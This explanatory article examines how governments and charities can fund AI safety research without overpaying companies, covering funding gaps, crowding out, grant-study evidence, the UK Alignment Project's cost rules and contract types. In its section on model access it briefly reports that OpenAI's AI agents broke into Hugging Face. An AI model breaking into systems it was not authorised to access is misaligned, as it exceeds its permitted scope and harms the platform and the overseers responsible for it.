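# Public and philanthropic funding of AI safety research without overpaying private partners

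## What it means to overpay a private partner

AI safety research is work on making artificial intelligence systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse. Governments and charities fund part of it. Their private partners are companies that receive some of this money or investors who put in their own money alongside it. Overpayment is the value a private partner receives beyond the minimum it would have accepted to take part. If a company would have built a safety tool for a grant of £1m, but no less, and the funder gave it £3m, the overpayment is £2m, however good the tool is.

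A funder cannot look up the minimum a company would have accepted. Only the company could know that figure, and it has no reason to disclose it. Funders can get closer to it without knowing it by using cost rules, shared funding, shares in the company, limits on returns, repayment, and payment on results.

### Why safety research needs outside money

A company pays for research when it expects to earn back what it spends. It can't expect that from much safety research, because most of the benefit goes to people who pay nothing for it, which economists call a positive externality. Once a developer publishes a method for catching deception in an AI model, its rivals can use the method too, and the people it protects from accidents won't know who protected them. The company could keep the method secret or sell licences to it, but then fewer developers would use it, and wide use is why a safety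 funder wanted the method.

Companies do pay for some safety work, because a model that follows instructions and keeps customers' data private is easier to sell. The shortfall is in work whose benefits go largely to people other than whoever pays for it. Wojciech Zaremba makes a similar distinction in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He co-founded OpenAI and runs the AI resilience programme of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. He writes that large firms can spend heavily on securing their own systems while organisations with fewer resources struggle to keep up, and that AI companies invest substantially in the safety of their models but the field still needs independent evaluators and public means of checking those models. *Project Tailwind*, a call for founders from Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder in the field, refers to critical problems "that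 no one owns". Both are funders explaining their own priorities, and neither measures the shortfall, so the case that it exists rests on the economic argument.

Funders pay companies for safety work that markets leave undone, because companies have the staff, the computing power and the models. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company, and that it does not intend to match that. Experiments on large models also need specialised chips that few universities or charities own in quantity.

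Access to models matters even when the money goes to a charity. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) describes how OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate after its own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI decided who could investigate, even though the grant paid for Redwood's expertise.

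All this weakens the funder's bargaining position, but a high price is not always an overpayment. If an engineer would not have taken the job for less, the salary is a cost of the work.

### Grants, contracts, loans and equity

A grant is money that a funder gives for an agreed purpose and that the recipient keeps if it meets the conditions. A company that receives a grant normally owns what it makes with the money, and so keeps any profit.

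Under a contract, the funder buys a specified piece of work and can refuse to pay if the company doesn't deliver it. The price usually includes a profit margin. The two sides can negotiate who owns the result, and a company that keeps the right to sell what it builds should accept a lower price than one that gives up that right.

The company must repay a loan on agreed dates, usually with interest, whether or not the project succeeds. The lender earns at most the interest, and it can lose the whole amount it lent if the company fails.

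Equity is part ownership of a company. The holder gets nothing if the company fails and a fixed fraction of its value, with no upper limit, if it prospers. Charitable funders already hold some equity. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (October 2026) reports that the foundation will receive part of the eventual proceeds of such holdings.

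### The running example

The following project is invented. A company could build an open tool for testing AI models, which any developer or regulator could download without charge. Building it would cost £2.0m. The tool itself brings in nothing, but the company might later sell advice or a hosted version to large customers. Its private value, meaning what the owners stand to earn from it, is nothing with 80% probability, £3m with 18% and £40m with 2%. On average that comes to

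0.80 × £0 + 0.18 × £3m + 0.02 × £40m = £1.34m.

The funding gap is the cost of a project minus the value its private owners can expect from it:

funding gap = £2.0m − £1.34m = £0.66m.

Without a grant, the owners would lose £0.66m on average by building the tool, so they don't build it. A grant of £0.66m makes them indifferent between building it and not, and anything above that is overpayment. If the funder pays the full £2.0m, it overpays by £1.34m.

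| Private value of the tool | Probability | Owners' gain with a £2.0m grant | Owners' gain with a £0.66m grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 80% | £0 | −£1.34m |
| £3m | 18% | £3m | £1.66m |
| £40m | 2% | £40m | £38.66m |
| Average | | £1.34m | £0 |

With the smaller grant, the company loses money four times out of five, but accepts because its gains in the remaining cases make up for the losses. That is a lot to ask of a small firm. It assumes that the company is indifferent to risk, so that it values a 2% chance of £40m the same as £0.80m in hand, and that both sides agree on the probabilities. It also assumes that the figures are present values, which already allow for money received in five years being worth less than money received today.

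The right payment depends a good deal on the assumptions. If the owners ignored the £40m outcome as too remote to plan on, they would value the project at £0.54m, and the gap would grow to £1.46m. If instead the chance of the £40m outcome were 4% and the chance of earning nothing were 78%, the private value would be £2.14m. That is more than the tool costs, so the company would build it without a grant. The right payment is £0.66m if the chance of the £40m outcome is 2% and zero if it is 4%, but nobody can tell which is correct before the tool exists.

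A commercial investor, who wants a return that makes up for the risk, would turn the project down, because even owning all of it would mean spending £2.0m on something worth £1.34m.

A government running an ordinary business subsidy scheme would judge it more favourably. A subsidy is public money or another advantage that a business gets on terms it could not find on the market, and it is usually meant to produce activity, such as research spending, jobs, or a laboratory in a region that lacks one. By that measure, the £2.0m of spending and the engineers on the payroll are the intended result. If the company later earned £40m, the ministry would publicise that as a success.

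A safety funder wants the tool to be open and in use at the least net cost, which is what the funder pays minus what it can expect to get back. Here the net cost cannot fall below £0.66m, whatever form the money takes. Lending on market terms or buying shares at their market price does not close the gap at all. Good terms keep the funder's expected loss to that £0.66m minimum. At £0.66m each, three such tools could be funded for the price of one full grant.

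### How overpayment happens

A funder can pay for work that would have happened anyway. This is a failure of additionality, the extent to which funding causes work that would not otherwise have been done. In the version of the example with a 4% chance of £40m, the company needs no grant, so all of a £2.0m grant is overpayment for a tool the public would have got free. Economists have studied for decades how often this happens with subsidies for business research.

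A funder can also pay more than the work costs. Suppose the company bills £2.5m for the £2.0m tool, by charging general overheads to the project or by pricing time on its own computers at the rate an outside customer would pay. The extra £0.5m is overpayment even if the gap is real. Government programmes such as the UK-led Alignment Project try to prevent this with rules on eligible costs, the spending that a funder agrees in advance to pay for. An auditor with the invoices can find this kind of overpayment.

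An audit will not find the later profit that a funder gives away. Under the full £2.0m grant, every invoice is accurate and the tool would not exist without the money, but the owners are still £1.34m better off on average. Four times in five the tool earns nothing, so there is no profit to find. About 60% of the average overpayment (£0.80m of the £1.34m) comes from the one outcome in fifty where the tool earns £40m, so terms that recover money only from modest successes leave most of the overpayment with the owners.

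These sums add up. A company that billed £2.5m and kept the later profit would receive £1.84m more than it needed.

A funder can also offer too little. If it offers £0.5m, the company declines and the tool is never built. Even a slight shortfall can have this result. If the funder thinks the tool is worth £10m to the public, losing it would be worse than overpaying a little. The funder should therefore offer somewhat more than its best estimate of the gap, in case that estimate is too low.

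### How much money there is

Charitable funding for AI safety grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, from a small base. Coefficient Giving, which draws mainly on the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, reported that its grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. In March 2026 it cautioned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because setting up new organisations leaves staff less time to enlarge existing grants. By late July its chief executive, Alexander Berger, was saying that its AI giving "might grow a lot", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

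The OpenAI Foundation is far richer and newer to giving on this scale. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). In 2024 it gave $7.6 million, of which Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identifies just under $2 million for AI safety. In March 2026 the Foundation promised to give at least $1 billion within a year. Its earlier promise of $25 billion has no time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026).

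Most of this is not for AI safety. By October 2026 the Foundation had distributed $855 million since March, a spokesperson said in La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026), but that total covers all its causes, including medical research and the effects of AI on jobs. The closest figure for safety is the more than $130 million in resilience grants that Zaremba said, at about the start of June, were nearing completion. Those grants cover the safety of models, but also defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so only part of the money is for research on the models themselves.

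Much larger sums may come from the sale of shares in AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the company's charitable commitments at about $144 billion, at a share price of $87.64. About $74 billion of that is stock in a fund that Anthropic owns, and the rest is employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts. The seven founders have separately promised 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but Anthropic's filing describes those pledges as voluntary and revocable.

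Little of the pledged money is available yet. Most shareholders face a lock-up of up to 180 days, during which they can't sell their shares, and the founders' lock-up can last a year. As of late November, the company fund had no timetable for payouts, and Canelakes notes that shares in donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants, may stay there indefinitely. The pledges also don't reserve anything for safety research, and charities working on malaria, cash transfers to poor households and wild animal welfare all hope for a share.

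Forecasts of the yearly flow are even rougher. In a widely read blog post of May 2026, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated intended giving at $37 billion or more a year, a calculation KSL calls napkin math. Berger projected about $40 billion a year for American philanthropy as a whole if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public, as Stan reported in September. Only Anthropic has done so. OpenAI postponed its listing and raised private money instead, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

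The money also depends on how well the companies whose products the research is meant to make safe do. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a handful of people close to the field how likely it was that the leading AI companies would lose about 80% of their value within two years. One relayed an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought it was, if anything, too low. These are guesses, but a fall of that size would cut Anthropic's $144 billion to about $29 billion. One respondent wondered whether this would matter much, since the world might need less safety research if AI had stalled.

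People who can judge projects are currently scarcer than pledged money. That gives funders a reason to pay in full and move on, since time spent bargaining over one grant delays others. In the example, though, the bargaining is over £1.34m on a £2.0m project, which would pay for a good deal of a grantmaker's time.

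## Would the company have done the work anyway?

Economists call it crowding out when a grant replaces money the company would have spent itself, so little or no extra work gets done. In an intermediate case, a company might have built a tool without a grant but kept it private, and the funder has then paid only for its publication.

### What companies pay for unaided

It is hard to measure how much AI companies already spend on safety, because much of that spending also improves their products. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of chatbots that make things up. A company that fixed this problem would win customers from its rivals, so it has good reason to pay for the research. Trout expects companies to deal with frequent failures that put customers off, but to neglect rare catastrophes, because preventing those brings no reliable advantage over competitors.

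The evidence for neglect is indirect. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's closure of a team working on the control of future systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have a higher priority. None of this measures spending. Trout, who argues for compulsory insurance, also works for a company that insures AI products.

### A model of safety spending

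In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety a market would supply if every company cared only about profit. Tsoy assumes that one provider owns a large language model and several competing firms build it into their products. For example, travel agencies might use it as a customer service chatbot. The chatbot cuts an agency's costs, but it sometimes does harm, such as by giving unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty. Safety training makes such accidents rarer. The provider can pay for training that improves the model for everyone, and each agency can pay for extra training that helps only itself.

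The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to pay for.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm chooses how much extra training to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

A firm's cost for each unit it produces is

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where n is the provider's training data and k is the firm's own. The cost would fall to a if training were perfect, and b sets the size of the accident costs that training can reduce. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data for being less relevant to the firm's business, and β sets how quickly accidents fall as the data grow.

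A firm keeps adding training until another pound spent on it would save less than a pound. If the firm reaches that point at 100 units, and the provider's training is worth 40 units to the firm, it adds 60. If the provider's contribution rises to 70, the firm adds only 30, and the product is as safe as before.

The provider bears no accident costs in the model, so it gains from safety only through the fee. Safer AI is worth more to the firms, and the provider gets part of that extra value through bargaining. With a subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it gets half. Suppose £1m of training by the provider would save the firms £1.5m in total. The provider would collect only £0.75m more in fees, so it would not do the training, although the provider and the firms together would be £0.5m better off. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do it, but each bargains separately,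 and only after the provider has made its choice.

Tsoy compares this outcome with the level of safety that would maximise the companies' combined profit, and with the level that would be best when consumers' gains from the products count too. The firms generally spend more on safety than would be best for combined profit, because a firm with lower accident costs takes customers from its rivals, and their loss cancels part of its gain. If enough firms sell similar products, they also spend more than would be best for companies and consumers together. On Tsoy's similarity scale, where 1 means identical products, this takes eight firms at a similarity of 0.5. The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. It generally spends less than would be best for combined profit while the firms are still adding training of their own.

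The effect of a subsidy therefore depends on who receives it. While the travel agencies are still adding training, a subsidy to the provider mostly replaces their spending, as in the step from 40 units to 70, unless it is large enough to take the provider past 100. An auditor at the provider would find extra training that the grant had caused, but the crowding out would be at the agencies, which received no grant. A subsidy to the agencies would raise the level of safety. If the provider's training already exceeds what the agencies would choose for themselves, they add nothing, and only a subsidy to the provider has any effect.

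Even a subsidy that improves safety can be mostly overpayment. Suppose doubling the training data halves a firm's accident costs (β = 1), and the provider's training does not help this firm. Under Tsoy's formula, a firm that spends £100,000 on training then also has £100,000 in accident costs. The table uses these invented figures to show the effect of a funder offering to pay 36% of the training bill.

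| | No subsidy | Funder pays 36% |
|---|---|---|
| Training bought | £100,000 | £125,000 |
| Firm's share of the bill | £100,000 | £80,000 |
| Funder's share of the bill | £0 | £45,000 |
| Firm's accident costs | £100,000 | £80,000 |
| Firm's total costs | £200,000 | £160,000 |

The firm buys a quarter more training but spends £20,000 less of its own money on it. If it had bought the £125,000 of training unaided, its total costs would have been £205,000, £5,000 more than if it had bought the smaller amount it would choose without a subsidy. A £5,000 payment, conditional on the firm buying the larger amount, would have been enough. The other £40,000 of the subsidy is overpayment, most of it for training the firm would have bought anyway. In the model, the provider would then take part of that £40,000 through a higher fee.

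The model rests on strong assumptions. Tsoy treats the firms as alike and assumes that AI does not help any of them enough to drive a rival out of business. Moving responsibility for accidents from the firms to the provider changes only the fee. Adding rival providers, which Tsoy considers in an extension of the model, also changes only the fee. Tsoy does not test the formulas on data from real companies. The model covers only smaller errors that become rarer in a predictable way with more training data. It leaves out catastrophic risks, which many safety funders care about most.

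### Research that rivals can copy

Trout's argument does cover catastrophic risks. A company has to pay for basic safety research before it sells anything, and the cost is the same however many customers it later has. Suppose a line of research costs £10m and saves a company £1 for every customer. A single company with 20 million customers would pay for it. If four companies had 5 million customers each, none of them would, even if they could keep the results secret. Similarly, in Tsoy's model, each firm wants less safety training when there are more firms in the market.

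Companies often can't keep their research secret because, as Trout notes, ideas and algorithms spread more easily than machinery does. Trout suspects that exploratory research suffers most. Companies have paid to refine established methods, such as training models on human ratings of the models' answers, because these methods improve products they already sell. They have less reason to pay for entirely new ways of building AI systems that might be safer. Trout admits that nobody knows how much of each kind of research will be needed.

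Trout's remedy is to make AI developers insure against catastrophes, ideally with a single insurer. That insurer would benefit from safety research no matter which of its customers used the results, so it wouldn't be harmed if they were copied. Trout still considers public grants essential.

Both papers point grantmakers towards work that rivals can copy and that protects people other than the customer. The open testing tool in the running example fits this description, but a private version that a company used to check its own chatbot would not.

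### What the company knows and the funder does not

The company knows its prospects better than the funder does, and it gains by understating them. Suppose it tells the funder that the tool is worth £0.5m to its owners, when they really expect £1.34m. The gap then appears to be

£2.0m − £0.5m = £1.5m.

The true gap is £0.66m, so if the funder pays £1.5m, it overpays by £0.84m. The grant increases by the full amount by which the company understates its prospects.

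This requires only a small lie. Leaving out the 2% chance of earning £40m lowers the private value to £0.54m, and then putting the chance of earning £3m at 17% instead of 18% lowers it to £0.51m. The funder could not easily prove either change wrong, even years later, because a tool that really had a 2% chance of earning £40m would still fail to earn it 98% of the time. The company may even believe the lower figures.

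A company that asks for too much may lose the grant, but that is a weak restraint if the funder thinks the tool is worth £10m to the public.

The funder could stop asking about prospects and offer every company the same £0.66m. A company with a 4% chance of the £40m outcome would take the money, even though it would have built the tool anyway. A company with a true gap of £1m would refuse. A flat offer therefore attracts the companies that need it least, a problem economists call adverse selection.

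### Evidence from research grants to small firms

Economists have tested for crowding out in the US Small Business Innovation Research programme, which paid out around $2.5 billion in 2017. Firms first compete for a small grant to test an idea, and the winners can then apply for a larger one to develop it. The government does not require firms to contribute their own money and takes no shares in return.

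Wallsten (2000), in *The Effects of Government-Industry R&D Programs on Private R&D*, found that the grants replaced firms' own research spending dollar for dollar. Firms that already do more research also win more grants, so comparing winners with other firms would have been misleading. To estimate the grants' effect, Wallsten therefore used differences in the programme budgets of the agencies to which firms could apply, because a larger budget means more awards but should not make a firm more inventive.

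Wallsten's *The R&D Boondoggle* uses data on 513 firms that applied for the larger grants between 1990 and 1992. Only companies listed on the stock market had to publish their research spending, so the main result rests on 81 observations. For each award, worth about $500,000, a firm cut its own research spending by about $530,000. Wallsten's published statistics imply a 95% range of roughly $80,000 to $980,000 for that cut, so the true figure could be much smaller than the grant or almost twice as large.

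Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, made a better comparison of winners and losers by looking at firms just above and just below the cut-off for US Department of Energy grants. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition without knowing how many would receive money, so these firms should be much alike apart from the grant. Howell found that an early grant about doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital (investors' money for young companies). In Howell's 2014 draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, the chance rose from 10% to 19%.

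Howell's *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (2019), a later report for the department, used data on more than 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013. An early grant of up to $150,000 raised a firm's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250%. It also raised employment by about 19% and revenue by 15%. The larger grant, of up to $1m, had no detectable effect on employment or revenue. It appeared to double weighted patents, but too few firms applied in each competition for Howell to compare firms with similar rankings. A simple comparison of winners and losers would overstate the grant's effect if the winners were already better firms.

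In *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a 2022 review of her own research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Howell concludes that the early energy grants did not crowd out private money on average, but that awards did seem to do so among larger firms that won many of them. Almost 40% of early winners never applied for the larger grant, and those who had raised venture capital were especially likely not to apply. She also reports that American tax credits for people who invest in young companies increased the number of such investments by about 18% but did not create detectable numbers of new technology firms or jobs, partly because investors claimed the credits on deals they would have made anyway.

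Wallsten's and Howell's results conflict less than they seem to. Wallsten measured research spending at listed companies, while Howell mostly measured how small firms fared, and found the largest effects among those short of money. Small firms may use a grant to do extra work, while established applicants may use it in place of their own funds. Howell's evidence is stronger, but it comes from a single department, and she notes that earlier studies, mostly of programmes outside the United States, reached conflicting conclusions.

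None of these studies measures AI safety work. Wallsten attributes the crowding out to the American programme choosing projects partly for their commercial promise, which private investors also look for. A safety funder that chooses work with little commercial promise should see less crowding out. But an AI company that can raise billions from investors has little in common with the cash-poor energy firms that benefited most in Howell's data.

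Howell's results also don't rule out overpayment. They show that the early grants changed what firms did, but grants smaller than $150,000 might have had the same effect.

### Testing a company's claim

Before making an award, a funder can ask the company to write down what it will do if it is turned down. The statement should say whether the company would still build the tool, how large it would be, when it would be ready and whether others could use it. Companies have an obvious reason to say they wouldn't build it. Wallsten makes the same objection to official reviews that surveyed only firms with grants, because a firm hoping for more money won't report that it didn't need the last award. Of the 513 firms in his data, 61 had won more than ten awards each in three years.

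Documents the company wrote for other readers are better evidence than what it tells the funder. A company that plays down its prospects to a grantmaker has reason to emphasise them to investors, so a sales forecast from its last fundraising may include the £40m outcome missing from the grant application. Budgets and job advertisements may show that work has already begun. But a company that expects these checks can leave the tool out of its investor pitch, or out of its budget until the funder has decided. Public funders must also apply the test of need in subsidy law.

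Letters from investors who turned the project down are weaker evidence than they seem. An investor would refuse to fund the £2.0m tool whether it were worth £1.9m or £0.1m to its owner, so the letters would look the same whether the funding gap was £0.1m or £1.9m. The company can also collect refusals easily, by asking too high a price for its shares or approaching investors who never back such projects. And a large developer with enough cash could pay for the tool without an investor.

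Competing bids come closest to revealing the gap. The funder describes the tool, asks several companies for the smallest grant they would accept, and chooses the lowest bid. Suppose a second company could build the same tool with a gap of £0.9m. If the first company knows this, it can win by bidding just under £0.9m. The funder then overpays by about £0.24m, compared with £0.84m when it believed the company's forecast. The funder could also promise to pay the winner the second-lowest bid. Each company then does best by bidding its true gap, because its own bid decides whether it wins but not what it is paid. The funder would again pay £0.9m.

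Bidders can collude to keep prices high. A company can also bid low to win and then deliver a poor tool, or ask for more money once the funder depends on it. Sometimes only one company can bid, as when the research needs access to a developer's unreleased model.

Bids are also hard to compare unless the funder specifies the work closely, but doing so can make the funding less effective. Howell and colleagues compared two kinds of US Air Force competition for small firms. Winning a competition on a narrowly specified topic had no measurable effect on whether the military adopted the technology or whether the firm later raised venture capital. Winning a competition where firms could propose their own ideas made both more likely.

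A funder can also learn from the applicants it rejects. Wallsten suggests following proposals that scored well but received no money. If most of them go ahead anyway, the funded projects probably would have gone ahead without the grant too. A rejected company could postpone its project in the hope of winning next time, but it would risk falling behind its competitors. Wallsten prefers to decide a small share of awards by lottery and then compare winners with losers. Companies can't influence the draw, but the funder has to turn away some projects it believes in. A funder that makes only a few grants to companies each year would also wait a long time for a clear answer.

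## Grants that pay only the cost of the work

A funder that can't find out how much funding a company needs can at least refuse to pay more than the work costs. It lists the eligible costs in advance, reimburses only those, and checks the accounts. This should stop a company from billing £2.5m for a tool that costs £2.0m to build, but it doesn't limit what the company later earns from the tool.

The main example in AI safety is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched it in July 2025. The project funds research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

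### Funders and awards

The project began with just over £15m from a coalition that included the Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that new funders, including OpenAI and Microsoft, raised the total to £27m in February 2026. OpenAI gave £5.6m of the total. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that a separate organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers OpenAI's money, and that OpenAI says its funding does not influence which projects win grants.

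The Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applicants. If the whole £27m went to those projects, the average award was £450,000. One award went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, for work on an AI system whose reasoning people can inspect. Another went to a group of economists, including Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems.

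In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that a second round would open that summer, in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The Institute later wrote on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants. In October the government announced another £120m for the Institute, but *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, mentions no new round of grants.

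### From application to final report

Applicants in the first round had six weeks to submit an expression of interest. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows them 500 words for the research problem, 500 for the deliverables and timetable, and 200 for the budget. The Institute assessed each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, novelty and practical use, and on whether the team could deliver the work with the resources it had asked for.

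Those criteria do not include whether the work would go ahead without the grant. The issue comes up only in the 200 words on the budget, where applicants should justify their need for financial help, according to the Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The Institute's earlier Challenge Fund, which offered academics and non-profits £50,000 to £200,000 per project, addressed the issue more directly. The Institute's *Grants* page says proposals to that fund should offer "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding".

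Shortlisted applicants had about four weeks to work with a research sponsor, an expert from the Institute who helped them improve their plan and budget. A separate panel then judged the full application, so sponsors did not assess proposals they had helped to write. The Institute tells applicants that a larger request won't hurt their chances if they can justify it, so they have no reason to ask for less than the full cost.

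Winners sign a funding agreement, which they usually can't negotiate, and should start work within about two weeks. They report on milestones, and the funders reimburse their spending monthly. If they can't finish the project, the funders review the case and may stop paying or ask for a partial refund, unless the recipient has a valid reason. The power to stop paying is probably more useful than the right to a refund, because a small organisation that has failed may have no money to return.

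At the end the recipient submits a final report, and the project team checks whether it has met the agreed outcomes. The recipient owns the results, though the Alignment Project can use them without charge.

### Which costs count

The Alignment Project pays 100% of eligible costs, normally between £50,000 and £1m per project. *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* allows the pay of people working directly on the project, materials and small equipment, travel, and the cost of acquiring software, data and cloud computing. Recipients need auditable records of staff time. They deduct the resale value of any equipment that outlasts the project. Materials from collaborators are listed at cost, so that partners can't add a profit margin.

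Overheads are harder to check. These are costs, such as rent, payroll administration and office computers, that support a project but aren't specific to it. Applicants can claim nothing for overheads, claim a flat 20% of labour costs, or calculate their own figure and submit it for review.

The flat rate saves time because it needs no supporting documents, but it pays some recipients too much. A team that spends £1.2m on labour would receive £240,000 for overheads even if they came to only £150,000. If its overheads were £400,000, it would calculate them instead so that it could claim more. Since applicants choose the method, most errors will be in their favour.

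The Institute does not pay for contingency (money set aside for unexpected costs), gifts, training, fines, lobbying or applying for more funding. It also does not pay for setting up a company, including registration, legal fees, a bank account and a website.

The table applies these rules to the running example, assuming the company asks for £2.5m. The £2.0m project is larger than the Institute normally funds, and a company might be offered investment instead of a grant, but the arithmetic is the same at any size.

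| Item | Company's request | Eligible | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff working on the tool | £1.20m | £1.20m | Time records support it |
| Computing | £0.70m | £0.50m | What the company pays, not what it would charge a customer |
| Small equipment and travel | £0.06m | £0.06m | Receipts support it |
| Overheads | £0.36m | £0.24m | 20% of labour |
| Contingency | £0.15m | £0 | Ineligible |
| Setting up a subsidiary, and gifts | £0.03m | £0 | Ineligible |
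| Total | £2.50m | £2.00m | |

The rules cut the bill by £0.5m. Refusing to pay for contingency burdens the recipient most, because research often costs more than planned. The Institute says extra funding may be available but does not guarantee it. If the tool ended up costing £2.15m, the company might have to pay the last £0.15m itself.

### Payment in arrears and small teams

Paying in arrears limits what a funder can lose, but recipients have to cover the costs until the money arrives. The Challenge Fund originally paid only when a project was complete, so a team with a six-month project costing £150,000 would have had to find that money elsewhere first. A new nonprofit with no reserves could not do that, though a university could.

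The Institute moved to monthly payments about three months after the fund's launch in March 2025, after comments from potential applicants. It said in *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* that the change would ease cash flow, particularly for smaller organisations, and let a wider range of teams take part. It did not say how many teams the old terms had put off. The Alignment Project also adopted monthly payments, and in exceptional cases it will consider making one payment before the work begins. It accepts researchers who work alone and may match them with a host organisation to receive and manage the grant.

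Monthly payment reduces the problem but does not remove it. The team in the example spends £25,000 a month. If the Institute took a month to process each claim, the team would have to cover two months' costs, or £50,000, and interest on a loan for that amount is unlikely to count as an eligible cost. The Institute could solve this by routinely advancing two months' money to small teams. It would then risk losing £50,000 if a team failed, but that risk seems reasonable in return for a wider choice of applicants.

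### Grants for non-profits, investment for companies

The Alignment Project typically gives grants to universities and non-profits, while companies may receive venture capital from the coalition's private funders in return for an equity stake. The Institute said in August 2025 that these investments would follow the standard venture capital model, and that details such as the timing of offers would come later. A £315,000 limit under subsidy law also applies to organisations that sell goods or services.

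The funding gap is a good reason for this division. If a university department built the testing tool and had no plans to sell anything, the tool's private value would be zero and the gap would be the full £2.0m, so a grant for 100% of the cost would not overpay the department. The same grant would overpay the company by £1.34m, though an investor could recover some of that, depending on the share price.

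The division is less clear in practice, because a university can license a tool or set up a company to sell it, which gives the tool a private value. The Institute also lets university spin-offs apply.

### Cost-plus and fixed-price contracts

A funder can also buy research under a contract, but it must then decide who bears the risk of a wrong cost estimate. A fixed-price contract sets the price in advance, so the company loses money if the work costs more than expected and keeps the savings if it costs less. A cost-plus contract reimburses the company's actual costs and adds a fee for profit, so the funder pays for overruns and keeps any savings.

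American agencies often pay for research through cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts. The company receives its allowable costs and a fee that does not change after the award, according to SamSearch's *FAR 16.306*, a commercial guide to the procurement rules. The U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* limits the fee to 10% of the estimated cost, or 15% for experimental, developmental or research work. The U.S. Code sets the same 15% limit for defence research.

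Both laws ban fees that are a percentage of whatever the company spends. Such a fee would reward waste. If the fee were 15% of actual cost, a company that overspent by £0.6m would earn another £0.09m.

The next table compares three ways of paying for the tool, which both sides expect to cost £2.0m. The grant reimburses costs up to £2.0m. The cost-plus contract adds a fixed fee of £0.3m, which is 15% of the expected cost, and the fixed-price contract pays £2.3m. The figures ignore later income from the tool.

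| Actual cost | Cost-only grant | Cost plus fixed fee | Fixed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.6m | Funder pays £1.6m; company makes £0 | Funder pays £1.9m; company makes £0.3m | Funder pays £2.3m; company makes £0.7m |
| £2.0m | Funder pays £2.0m; company makes £0 | Funder pays £2.3m; company makes £0.3m | Funder pays £2.3m; company makes £0.3m |
| £2.6m | Funder pays £2.0m; company loses £0.6m | Funder pays £2.9m; company makes £0.3m | Funder pays £2.3m; company loses £0.3m |

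The grant is the harshest of these arrangements for the company, which gains nothing from savings and must pay the full cost of any overrun unless the funder agrees to pay more. A company would accept those terms only if it expected to benefit in another way, such as by selling a product later.

A company gains the most from exaggerating its costs when the price is fixed. If it persuades the funder that the £2.0m tool will cost £2.4m, a price set at 15% above the estimate rises from £2.3m to £2.76m, and the company keeps the extra £0.46m. Under the cost-plus contract, the same exaggeration raises only the fee, by £0.06m. But a company on a cost-plus contract has little reason to economise, so the funder has to monitor its spending.

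NDIA's *Comparison of Major Contract Types* (2016), a chart of American contracts, describes fixed-price contracts as generally not appropriate for research and development. That is sensible when nobody can estimate the cost, because a company facing a possible £0.6m overrun will ask for a higher price to cover it. Under a cost-plus contract, according to the chart, the company needs an adequate accounting system and the government must check during the work that the company's methods are efficient. A five-person start-up may not have an adequate accounting system.

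A contract can also set a formula for sharing the difference between the estimated and actual cost. With an even split, a £0.6m overrun would cost each side £0.3m. The US Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 16 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) lists several incentive contracts of this general kind.

### How ARIA pays companies

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government created to fund ambitious research, is willing to pay a company's full costs. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme develops ways to prove mathematically that critical computer systems are safe, using AI for much of the work. Most of the teams on the programme's *Funded projects* page come from universities, but companies can apply.

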